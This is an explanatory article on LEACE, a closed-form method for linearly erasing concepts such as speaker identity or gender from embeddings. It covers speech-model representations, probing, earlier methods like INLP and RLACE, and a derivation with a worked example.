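# LEACE: closed-form linear concept erasure and the removal of speaker and sound information from audio representations

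## What audio embeddings contain and what it means to erase a concept

Concept erasure edits the vectors inside a neural network, called embeddings or representations, to remove one attribute of the input, such as the speaker's identity, while changing everything else as little as possible. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a formula that does this in one step. Belrose and colleagues (2023) derived it and tested it on language models. They proved that no linear classifier can detect the attribute afterwards, at least on the data used to compute the formula's averages. Researchers have since applied LEACE to speech models, usually to remove the speaker's identity or gender.

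### From a recording to a set of vectors

Much of the work on erasure in audio uses two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both take in the raw waveform at 16,000 measurements a second. Seven convolutional layers (filters that slide along the signal) shorten it by a factor of 320, producing one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, report that each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound. A Transformer, the type of network also used in language models, then processes the sequence of frames through 12 more layers in the smaller version of each model and 24 in the large one. Every layer produces a new vector for each frame, with 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the large one. In the smaller version, ten seconds of speech becomes roughly 500 vectors at each of 12 layers, so the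 term "the embedding" is ambiguous unless the layer is specified. Each Transformer layer also mixes information between frames, so a frame's vector reflects the whole recording and not only its own 25 milliseconds.

The models learn without transcripts, by predicting hidden parts of the audio. wav2vec 2.0 hides about half of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and learns to pick the right content for each hidden frame from a set that includes 100 wrong candidates from the same recording. In *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), a clustering algorithm instead sorts frames into 100 groups by their acoustics, and the model learns to predict the group of each hidden frame. A second round of training uses 500 groups, made by clustering the first model's vectors.

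A developer can then build a speech recogniser by adding a small output layer and training on transcribed speech. The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate, which is the number of words it replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Baevski and colleagues reached 1.8% with 960 hours of transcribed speech and 4.8% with ten minutes, on the easier of the two test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Researchers working on erasure mostly use the word error rate to measure how much an edit worsens recognition.

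Many tasks need one vector per recording, usually a pooled embedding made by averaging the frame embeddings over time. Phones, the individual speech sounds, change many times a second and largely cancel out in the average, while the voice and the room stay much the same throughout. Pooling therefore favours information about the voice and the room, which people often want to erase. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) used the average over an utterance as a proxy for the speaker, because earlier work had found that it represents the speaker well.

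Embeddings of general audio often have one vector for a whole clip instead of one per frame. CLAP, which learns from pairs of sound clips and text descriptions, represents each clip as a single vector of 512 numbers. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) fed it white noise, single notes, speech and full songs. Most of these clips have no speaker, so they studied attributes such as reverberation and loudness, which are quantities rather than classes.

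### Probes and their scores

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. For example, speaker identity has one outcome per person, and gender has two in most speech corpora. To test whether embeddings contain information about a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the embedding alone. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's components for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use products, thresholds and distances, and sometimes detects information that a linear probe misses.

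A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For example, *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.3% accuracy on validation recordings for predicting emotion from the smaller version of HuBERT. But about 84% of the corpus comes from collections in which every recording is labeled "neutral", so always guessing "neutral" would be right for at least that share of the corpus.

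For concepts with two classes, many studies use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that ignores the embedding scores 0.5 however unequal the classes are, so scores for rare and common attributes are comparable.

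Choosing how powerful a probe to use takes judgement. Chiu and colleagues point out that a simple probe may miss information encoded in a complicated form, while a powerful one may succeed more because of its own capacity than because of what the embedding contains. If a probe succeeds on new recordings after erasure, the concept is still there, but if it fails, a different probe might still find the concept.

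### What the vectors hold besides the words

Speakers sound different mainly because the shape of the throat and mouth strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, producing a profile called the spectral envelope. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) resynthesised speech so that it kept either the original speaker's envelope or the original speaker's pitch, with the other taken from someone else. On one speaker-recognition system, the speech retained 79.3% of the original same-speaker similarity when the envelope was kept and 26.2% when only the pitch was kept. On a second system the gap was much smaller, 92.4% against 82.0%. The envelope also distinguishes one vowel from another, so a model that uses the envelope to recognise words also picks up information about the speaker's voice.

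That is a plausible account of how speaker information gets into the embeddings, but it does not explain why training leaves it there. In wav2vec 2.0, the wrong candidates come from the same recording as the right one, so knowing who is speaking should help little in choosing between them. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) describes the same puzzle in an older model, contrastive predictive coding, and leaves it open. Using a single frame from the larger of the two versions tested, a linear probe identified the speaker from among 40 with an error of 0.45%, whereas a probe for the phone was wrong a quarter of the time.

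HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 look similar. Chiu and colleagues used a small neural network to probe pooled embeddings from 11 speech models for 1,327 speakers. At the best layer of HuBERT's smaller version, the probe identified the speaker with 75.0% accuracy and gender with 98.5%. With the large version of WavLM, a related model, it reached 99.5% for both. The test set held only 200 utterances, so each one changes these accuracies by half a point. Random guessing among 1,327 equally common speakers would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested only 20 speakers, for a chance level of 5%, and got 99.5% accuracy from HuBERT's fifth layer and 95.3% from its last.

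The amount of speaker information varies by layer, but choosing a late layer is not a dependable way to remove it. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, found that speaker accuracy in wav2vec 2.0 peaks in the early layers and phone accuracy in the middle ones. However, several of the larger models that Chiu and colleagues examined lose some speaker information in the middle layers and regain it near the top.

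Gender is, if anything, easier to find. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, looked for the directions along which pooled WavLM embeddings vary most. The first direction tracked pitch and gender, and the second tracked loudness and speaking rate. When they shifted the frame embeddings along the first direction and converted them back into sound, average pitch varied between 100 and 300 Hz while loudness changed by only 5 decibels. Accent also shows up in averages. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) represents an accent as the difference between the mean pooled embeddings of two groups of speakers, and LEACE removes such differences between group means.

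Audio embeddings carry traces of the room and the microphone even when no one is speaking. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cut the speech out of clinical recordings and computed wav2vec 2.0 embeddings from the remaining silence. In a corpus of people who stutter, a classifier used these embeddings to distinguish recordings made in the clinic from those made at University College London, with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect). Full recordings gave 0.85. Noise reduction lowered the score for silence to 0.66, which suggests that the classifier had relied heavily on background sound. In another corpus, a classifier using only silence separated people with dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control, from people without it, scoring 0.90 against 0.87 for full recordings. However, that corpus has 15 speakers, so the test involved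 about three of them, and in one of the Parkinson's corpora silence gave far worse results than speech. Even so, a classifier sold as a disease detector may be detecting the room where the recording was made.

General audio embeddings behave similarly. Linear probes recovered reverberation time and loudness from CLAP on all five of Martel and colleagues' datasets, explaining at least 67% of the variance in reverberation time and 76% in loudness. But on four of the five datasets, linear probes failed to recover the spectral centroid, the average frequency of a sound weighted by energy, while nonlinear probes did well. Linear erasure may therefore leave some information that nonlinear probes can still recover.

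### Why remove a concept

Privacy is the most obvious reason to erase a concept. Organisations increasingly share embeddings instead of raw data. He and colleagues describe a case with medical images, in which a hospital releases embeddings for an agreed diagnostic task and a recipient trains a probe to predict something else, such as a patient's past treatment. Similarly, if a clinic shares speech embeddings, a recipient could use them to identify patients. An attacker can use any kind of probe, so a guarantee against linear probes gives only partial protection.

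Someone who builds a classifier on top of the embeddings worries instead that it will rely on the wrong information. Belrose and colleagues mention fairness, where a classifier should not base its decisions on gender or race. Erasure is also useful for robustness, since a disease detector that relies on room acoustics will probably fail in another hospital. In both cases the builder knows what kind of classifier will use the embeddings, and if it is linear, a linear guarantee may be enough.

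Erasure can also help test whether a model uses a concept. A probe can show that a speech recogniser's embeddings contain gender, but not that the recogniser uses it. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, therefore erased gender inside wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and compared the word error rate before and after. A rise is evidence that the model uses gender only if the erasure has not also damaged information about the words, so the edit needs to be small.

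Concept erasure changes the embedding vectors and leaves the original recording as it was. Voice anonymization instead changes the waveform, so that a listener hears a different voice. Retraining changes the network's weights, so that it stops producing the unwanted information.

### Means, covariance and projection

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how a linear eraser works. Suppose a model gives each recording two numbers, so that each recording can be plotted as a dot on a graph. Half of the dots belong to speaker A and half to speaker B. The mean, or centre, of A's dots is (3, 2) and the mean of B's is (1, 1), so the mean of all the dots is (2, 1.5).

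Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is zero when there is no linear trend between them. To compute it for a label, one has to turn the label into numbers. One-hot coding gives each class its own column, with a 1 for recordings in that class and a 0 for all others, so A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). The cross-covariance matrix holds the covariance of every embedding component with every label column. Because the columns contain only zeros and ones, Belrose and colleagues can write each entry as

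Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

the share of the class times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean. Here A's column is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 and 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25, and B's column is −0.5 and −0.25. Both point along the line that joins the two centres. If the centres coincided, every entry would be zero, and the reverse holds too.

A projection flattens the cloud, and applying it a second time changes nothing further. To remove a direction v of length one from an embedding z, Liu and colleagues subtract the part of z that lies along v:

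z′ = z − (zᵀv)v.

Removing the component along v = (2, 1)/√5, the direction from B's centre to A's, moves both centres to (−0.2, 0.4). All the dots now lie on one line at right angles to v, and any weighted sum of their two components has the same average for A as for B. If A's dots spread more widely than B's along that line, a nonlinear probe can still use the difference to tell A from B.

The edit also destroys whatever else varied along v, perhaps the contrast between two vowels. In a real embedding the loss is proportionally smaller, because a concept with two classes takes up one direction out of 768 and a concept with k classes takes up at most k − 1. Information about the words may survive, since Liu and colleagues found the main speaker directions nearly at right angles to the phone directions, with an average similarity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gubian and colleagues report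 largely separate directions in wav2vec 2.0 across several languages. LEACE also tilts the line on which the dots land to fit the shape of the cloud, so the line need not be perpendicular to v. The tilt keeps the average movement of the dots as small as possible.

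## Removal methods before 2023: adversarial training, repeated projection and spectral removal

Before LEACE, researchers developed most removal methods on text, to remove gender or race from word vectors and from the embeddings of the language model BERT. Some methods retrained the network so that its embeddings would no longer contain the concept. Others left the network unchanged and projected the concept out of the finished embeddings, as in the two-speaker example. The projection methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction to remove.

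### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, three networks learn together. An encoder turns the input into an embedding, a classifier uses the embedding for the main task, and an adversary learns to predict the unwanted concept from the same embedding. Developers usually put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the embedding forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient flowing back from the adversary by −λ, so the encoder is updated to make the adversary's predictions worse. A larger λ gives more weight to weakening the adversary relative to the main task.

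A concept can remain in an encoder's embeddings after the adversary's accuracy drops to chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this on tweets by training a new classifier on the finished encoder's embeddings. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50%. In one test the task was sentiment and the concept was the author's race, which an earlier model had inferred from location and wording. The adversary scored 49.0%, but the new classifier, with the same architecture and data, scored 56.0%. It reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

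Across four pairings of task and concept, new classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% without an adversary. Adversarial training removed some of the information, though accuracy for gender fell only from 60.1% to 58.5%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, accuracy for race fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the sentiment task.

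The gap probably arises because the encoder is trained against only one adversary, with the weights that adversary has at that moment, and a classifier trained from scratch can find other patterns. Overfitting does not explain the gap, since new classifiers also recovered the concepts from the encoder's own training tweets. Retraining also produces a different model, so it cannot show what information an existing model uses.

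### Iterative nullspace projection

The first projection methods for word vectors relied on directions that people chose by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used trained classifiers to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for a concept with two classes:

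1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings.
2. Take its weight vector w and multiply every embedding by P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), which removes the component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and project out its weight vector as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

The nullspace is the set of vectors that a classifier's weights score as zero. Projecting the data onto it makes that classifier useless, but a new classifier trained on the result can usually still separate the classes. In the example with speakers A and B, the centres were (3, 2) and (1, 1). Suppose both clouds of dots slant upwards to the right so that the best linear classifier uses only the first number. Projecting that number out leaves A's dots centred on 2 and B's on 1, so a new classifier can still partly tell them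 apart. A second round removes the second number too, leaving nothing. Projecting out the line between the centres, as before, would have taken one round and kept one dimension.

INLP usually uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that the SVM's direction therefore depends on the points at the edges of the two classes, and most interior points have no influence. Two datasets with the same outline can give the same w, but projecting it out may mix the classes thoroughly in one dataset and hardly at all in the other.

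Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the successive directions are at right angles to one another and that the rounds combine into a single projection. They did not prove how many rounds a concept needs, and the stopping rule shows only that the last classifier failed. On 300-dimensional word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. After the removal of ten hand-picked directions, a linear classifier scored 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. On BERT embeddings of short biographies, 300 rounds lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 80.9% to 75.2%.

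### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether a model relies on a concept. They computed BERT's embedding of each word, removed a grammatical property from it, passed the edited embedding to the output layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Krishnan and colleagues' test of gender in speech recognisers follows the same logic.

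Two controls tested whether other damage to the embedding explained a fall in accuracy. The first removed the same number of random directions. The second gave the removed label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the fall.

When INLP removed 264 directions to erase coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the loss came from the particular directions INLP had chosen. A linear probe detected the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against a chance level of 59.3%, but removing that information did not lower word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not clearly related to how much word prediction suffered.

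INLP removes too much when a concept has many classes, because each round can remove one direction per class. To erase 41 types of grammatical relation, it removed 738 directions from embeddings with 768 components. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so little of the drop can be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. Elazar and colleagues also warned that the classifiers may pick up features that merely correlate with the property, so a fall in accuracy is only tentative evidence that the property has a causal role.

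### How a probe damages unrelated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a theorem that supports this worry in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assumed that the embedding has separate components for, say, gender and profession, and that a linear classifier can predict gender with 100% accuracy from the gender components alone. These conditions should favour the probe, because using the profession components cannot improve its accuracy.

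But a maximum-margin classifier such as an SVM is also trained to keep the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. If profession happens to separate those examples by gender, putting some weight on profession widens the margin, and by the theorem the probe will do so. Logistic regression does the same if trained for long enough.

Suppose each embedding holds a profession value p and a gender value g, and the probe's direction is (1, 2)/√5 when it should be (0, 1). Projecting out that direction turns p into (4p − 2g)/5, which mixes gender into the profession value. Two people with the same profession value, p = 1, but gender values of 3 and −3 end up at −0.4 and 2. A classifier that uses only the sign of p ignored gender before the projection, but would now assign them different professions. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. Further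 rounds keep shortening the vectors, and enough rounds can destroy all the information.

The theorem shows that the probe's weight on profession is not zero but does not give its size, so the practical damage has to be measured experimentally. In tests on three text tasks and one synthetic task, the damage from INLP grew with the correlation between task and concept, until the task classifier was no more accurate than chance. Even when a classifier had not used the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy.

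A fall in accuracy in amnesic probing may come from the loss of information other than the concept, which weakens the method. Removing the same number of random directions controls for this only partly, because random directions do not target features that correlate with the concept. Adversarial training also relies on a probe, and Kumar and colleagues found that it left much of the concept in place.

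### Choosing one good projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the best projection directly. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ)).

Here xₙ is an embedding, yₙ its label, ℓ the loss, and g⁻¹ a function that turns the score into a prediction. The predictor is trained to minimize the loss and the projection to maximize it. Unlike gradient reversal, this method does not change the network's weights, and the projection can raise the loss only by deleting k directions from the embeddings.

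For a numerical label and squared error, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction Xᵀy, which for centred data is the covariance between the embedding and the label. The best linear prediction then has an error equal to the variance of y, the same as always guessing the average. INLP's first round instead removes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the weights of the best linear regression. The two directions generally differ when the embedding's components correlate with one another, so INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

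Classification has no such formula. The game is hard to solve because the set of projection matrices is not convex: an average of two projections is usually not a projection. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* therefore widens the set to include these averages and alternates between small improvements to θ and P. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) starts from the same game and has the same difficulty. Experiments are then needed to check whether the result erases a class label completely.

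In the experiments, removing one direction from BERT embeddings of biographies lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority. Accuracy on profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 directions for the same effect on gender and lowered accuracy on profession to 71.9%. Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with gradient reversal as a baseline. The adversaries were close to chance during training, but new classifiers still predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, a much larger failure than the one Elazar and Goldberg had reported.

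### Removing the difference of means

Mean projection, used by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, is simpler still. It projects out the difference between the class means, as in the two-speaker example. On the word vectors that the INLP team had used, one projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP.

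INLP had appeared to improve the word vectors, raising the correlation between their similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.478 by following one mean projection with 34 random ones. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender.

A few outliers can pull a mean away from the bulk of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that uses the Tukey median, a central point with many data points on every side of it. They proved that after this projection any linear classifier makes at least n/(d + 1) errors, rounded up, where n is the number of points in each class and d is the number of dimensions. For 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, that is 25 errors among 15,000 words, far fewer than the 7,500 expected by chance. They tested only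 the version with means because the Tukey median is very slow to compute in so many dimensions.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the cross-covariance matrix between embeddings and labels, then factorises it by singular value decomposition. This gives a list of directions in the embedding, ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels, and SAL projects out the top k directions. Because it trains no classifier, SAL took 0.03 seconds on the word vectors, compared with 50 seconds for INLP, and 0.37 seconds on a set of tweets, compared with 100 minutes for INLP.

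Removing one direction from the word vectors with SAL left linear accuracy on gender at 100%, and removing two brought it to 50.2%. A cross-covariance matrix for two classes has only one direction to remove, so the need for a second suggests that the computation did not subtract the means first. In a sentiment task where sentiment correlated strongly with the writer's dialect, SAL kept accuracy at 72% while INLP lowered it to 52%, close to chance. The gap in true positive rate between the two dialect groups fell from 0.40 to 0.18 with SAL and to 0.01 with INLP, though a classifier that guesses will show almost no gap. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from the word vectors after SAL had removed 30 directions, so Shao and colleagues added a kernel version.

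None of these papers proved that its method leaves a class label linearly guarded. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes the common linear erasers as approximations to that condition. Belrose and colleagues later proved in *LEACE* that mean projection achieves it, and that SAL does too if it removes every direction in the cross-covariance matrix. When there are only two classes, these two methods perform the same computation.

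The worry about outliers is consistent with the proof, because guardedness concerns convex losses, not accuracy. Suppose nine of speaker A's dots lie at 1 and one lies at −9, while all ten of speaker B's lie at 0. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 dots correctly. Belrose and colleagues also showed that mean projection and SAL, which lack LEACE's tilt, generally move the embeddings further than necessary.

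## The 2023 result: equal class means and the LEACE formula

Researchers developed earlier erasure methods, such as repeatedly training a classifier and projecting out its weights, and then measured how well they worked. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues first defined what an eraser has to achieve. They proved that an eraser meets this definition exactly when it gives every class the same average representation, and then found the smallest edit that does so.

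### Linear guardedness

Let X be the embedding of a randomly chosen recording and Z its one-hot label, with k classes. A linear predictor computes one score per class, η(x) = Θx + c, where Θ is a matrix of weights and c is a vector of constants. A loss function L(η, z) measures how bad those scores are when the true label is z. The loss is convex if averaging two sets of scores never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Cross-entropy (the loss in logistic regression), squared error and the hinge loss of SVMs are convex. The error rate is not convex, because it jumps when a score crosses a threshold.

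If Θ is zero, the predictor gives every recording the same scores, whatever its embedding. Belrose and colleagues use the term "trivially attainable loss" for the lowest loss such a constant predictor can reach. With cross-entropy, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data. For two equally common speakers, this loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

By definition, X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, X makes the lowest loss that a linear predictor can reach as high as possible, compared with any other random vector that could take its place. This definition extends the one in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, which uses only cross-entropy and tolerates a small gap ε. Checking it directly would mean trying every convex loss and every linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues proved that these five statements are equivalent:

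1. The embeddings linearly guard the concept.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the trivially attainable one.
3. The mean embedding of every class equals the overall mean, E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
4. Every component of the embedding has zero covariance with every label column.
5. Every linear predictor has the same average output for every class.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because a predictor can always ignore its input. Its lowest reachable loss therefore never exceeds the trivially attainable loss, and equals it when the input is constant. Statement 5 follows from statement 3 because the average score of a class is the score of its average embedding. Belrose and colleagues call statement 5 statistical parity, a term from fairness research, but here it refers to average scores, not to the decisions made from them.

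### Why equal means are sufficient and necessary

Suppose that every class has the same mean, and take any linear predictor. Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. Replacing the scores of each recording with the average scores of its class can therefore never raise the loss:

E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(Θ E[X | Z] + c, Z)] = E[L(Θ E[X] + c, Z)].

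The equality on the right holds because the class means are equal. The last expression is the loss of a constant predictor, which outputs Θ E[X] + c for every recording, so no linear predictor beats the best constant. The argument uses no property of the loss except convexity, so it applies to every convex loss. It fails for nonlinear predictors because their average score for a class generally differs from their score for the class's average embedding.

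For the converse, a single loss is enough. With cross-entropy, a function called softmax turns the scores into class probabilities qⱼ, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class j is qⱼ − Zⱼ. Start from the best constant predictor, for which qⱼ equals the class share pⱼ, and ask whether changing the weights of class j would help. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to those weights is

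E[(pⱼ − Zⱼ)X] = pⱼE[X] − pⱼE[X | Z = j] = −Cov(X, Zⱼ).

If the mean of class j differs from the overall mean, this gradient is not zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss below the trivially attainable value. Guardedness under cross-entropy therefore requires equal class means. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for a wider family of losses with suitable derivatives. The calculation also shows that the cross-covariance is the direction in which logistic regression would first move its weights if training started from the best constant guess.

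Statement 4 restates the earlier formula for the cross-covariance, in which each entry is a class share times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean. In a blog post on a variant of LEACE, the research group EleutherAI writes column j of the matrix as pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)δⱼ, where δⱼ is the mean of class j minus the mean of all other recordings. A rare speaker's column is small because pⱼ is small, but guardedness still requires it to be zero. The eraser therefore has to remove a whole direction for a rare speaker, just as for a common one.

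### The condition on an eraser

LEACE uses affine maps, which multiply the embedding by a matrix and add a constant: r(x) = Px + b. The covariance between the edited embedding and the label is

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣxz,

where Σxz is the cross-covariance matrix of the original embeddings. The constant b drops out. An affine map therefore guards the concept exactly when P sends every column of Σxz to zero.

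For each recording the label columns add up to 1, and a constant has no covariance with anything, so the columns of Σxz add up to zero and at most k − 1 of them are independent. Removing 40 speakers therefore takes at most 39 directions. The class means of the 1,327 speakers in the study by Chiu and colleagues would almost certainly span all 768 embedding dimensions of a smaller speech model, and even all 1,024 of a large one. Only the zero matrix sends every direction to zero, so the eraser would replace every embedding with the overall mean. Someone who wants to remove speaker identity from a large corpus with exact LEACE and keep other information has to use fewer speaker classes than the embedding has dimensions.

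LEACE removes these directions completely, even when the covariances are tiny. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concept is an entire second embedding, and the cross-covariance between the two embeddings is an invertible matrix. LEACE then maps every embedding to zero, although some of the covariances are small, so the edited embedding explains none of the variance in the three quantities the example tracks. Estimation makes the problem worse, because covariances computed from a finite sample are almost never exactly zero. The paper uses a regularised variant for learned embeddings.

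### Deriving the formula

Many matrices satisfy PΣxz = 0, including the zero matrix. Belrose and colleagues chose the map that minimizes the average squared distance between the original and edited embeddings, E‖r(X) − X‖². The best constant is b = E[X] − P E[X], which leaves the overall mean unchanged. This reduces the problem to embeddings whose mean is zero.

Each row of P produces one component of the new embedding, and the condition PΣxz = 0 applies to each row separately. The problem therefore splits into finding, for each component Xᵢ of the old embedding, the weighted sum of the old components that stays as close as possible to Xᵢ while having zero covariance with the labels.

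These small problems would be ordinary geometry if the embedding's components were uncorrelated and had variance 1, because the average squared difference between two weighted sums of the components would then equal the squared distance between their weight vectors. Whitening replaces the embedding X with WX, whose components do have these properties. The whitening matrix W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σxx, or the pseudo-inverse of the square root if the embeddings do not vary in some directions.

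Write the old component as Xᵢ = aᵀWX and the new one as gᵀWX. The new component has zero covariance with the labels if gᵀWΣxz = 0, which means that g is at right angles to every column of WΣxz. The closest such g to a is its perpendicular projection, obtained by subtracting the part of a that lies in the space spanned by those columns. Solving this for every component and putting the results together gives the LEACE formula:

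r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣxz, so it is the matrix that *LEACE* writes as P with WΣxz as a subscript. W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W and undoes the whitening. Applying the formula to one embedding takes four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean and multiply by W to whiten the embedding.
2. Use Q to keep only the part that lies in the directions associated with the concept.
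3. Multiply this part by W⁺ to return it to the original scale.
4. Subtract the result from the original embedding.

Fitting the eraser requires only the overall mean, the covariance matrix and the cross-covariance matrix, with no training loop and no number of rounds to choose. Because the result is a fixed matrix and a constant, a developer can merge it into the weights of the network's next linear layer, so the edit adds no computing time.

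Average squared distance treats all directions alike, but the next layer of a network may be far more sensitive to some than to others. Belrose and colleagues therefore allowed any norm that comes from an inner product, ‖v‖² = vᵀMv, where M sets the importance of each direction. In coordinates that make M diagonal, the average squared distance under this norm is a sum of the average squared changes in each component, with nonnegative weights. LEACE minimises each of those changes separately, so the weights don't affect the solution. The same formula is therefore optimal for every such norm, and users don't need to know in advance which directions matter. The result covers only affine maps that guard the concept, and it concerns how far embeddings move, which is not always a good measure of how much useful information they lose.

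For two classes the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let w = Σxx⁻¹δ, assuming that the covariance matrix is invertible. Then

r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − E[X]) / (wᵀδ).

Up to scale, w is the weight vector from a linear regression of the label on the embedding. LEACE uses w to measure how far to move an embedding, then moves it along δ, the direction of the line through the two class centres. Mean projection uses δ for both steps. INLP's first round, with linear regression as the classifier, uses w for both and leaves the class means unequal unless w and δ are parallel.

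### A worked example

An example from *LEACE* shows how much the choice of projection can matter. Let x₁ and z be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. In a speech model, x₁ might stand for something about the words and z for the speaker's gender, so that x₂ mixes the two. There are four equally likely embeddings:

| Original (x₁, x₂) | Concept z | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
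|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second component. Mean projection and SAL both compute an orthogonal projection, which sets that component to zero. Two of the four points move by 2 and the other two do not move, so the average squared movement is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

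LEACE uses the covariance matrix, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the cross-covariance with z, which is (0, 1). The whitening matrix has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. Whitening turns the cross-covariance into (−1, 2)/√5, which has length 1 and is the direction Q keeps. Whitening the point (1, 2) gives (1, 3)/√5, whose component along the kept direction is (−1 + 6)/5 = 1. Undoing the whitening turns this component into (0, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 2) leaves (1, 1).

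For any point in the example, the amount subtracted is x₂ − x₁, which equals z, so the new embedding is (x₁, x₁). Every point moves by exactly 1, so the average squared movement is 1, half that of the orthogonal projection. LEACE also projects the points onto a line, but the line is tilted, and each point reaches it by moving vertically instead of at right angles to the line. This is an oblique projection.

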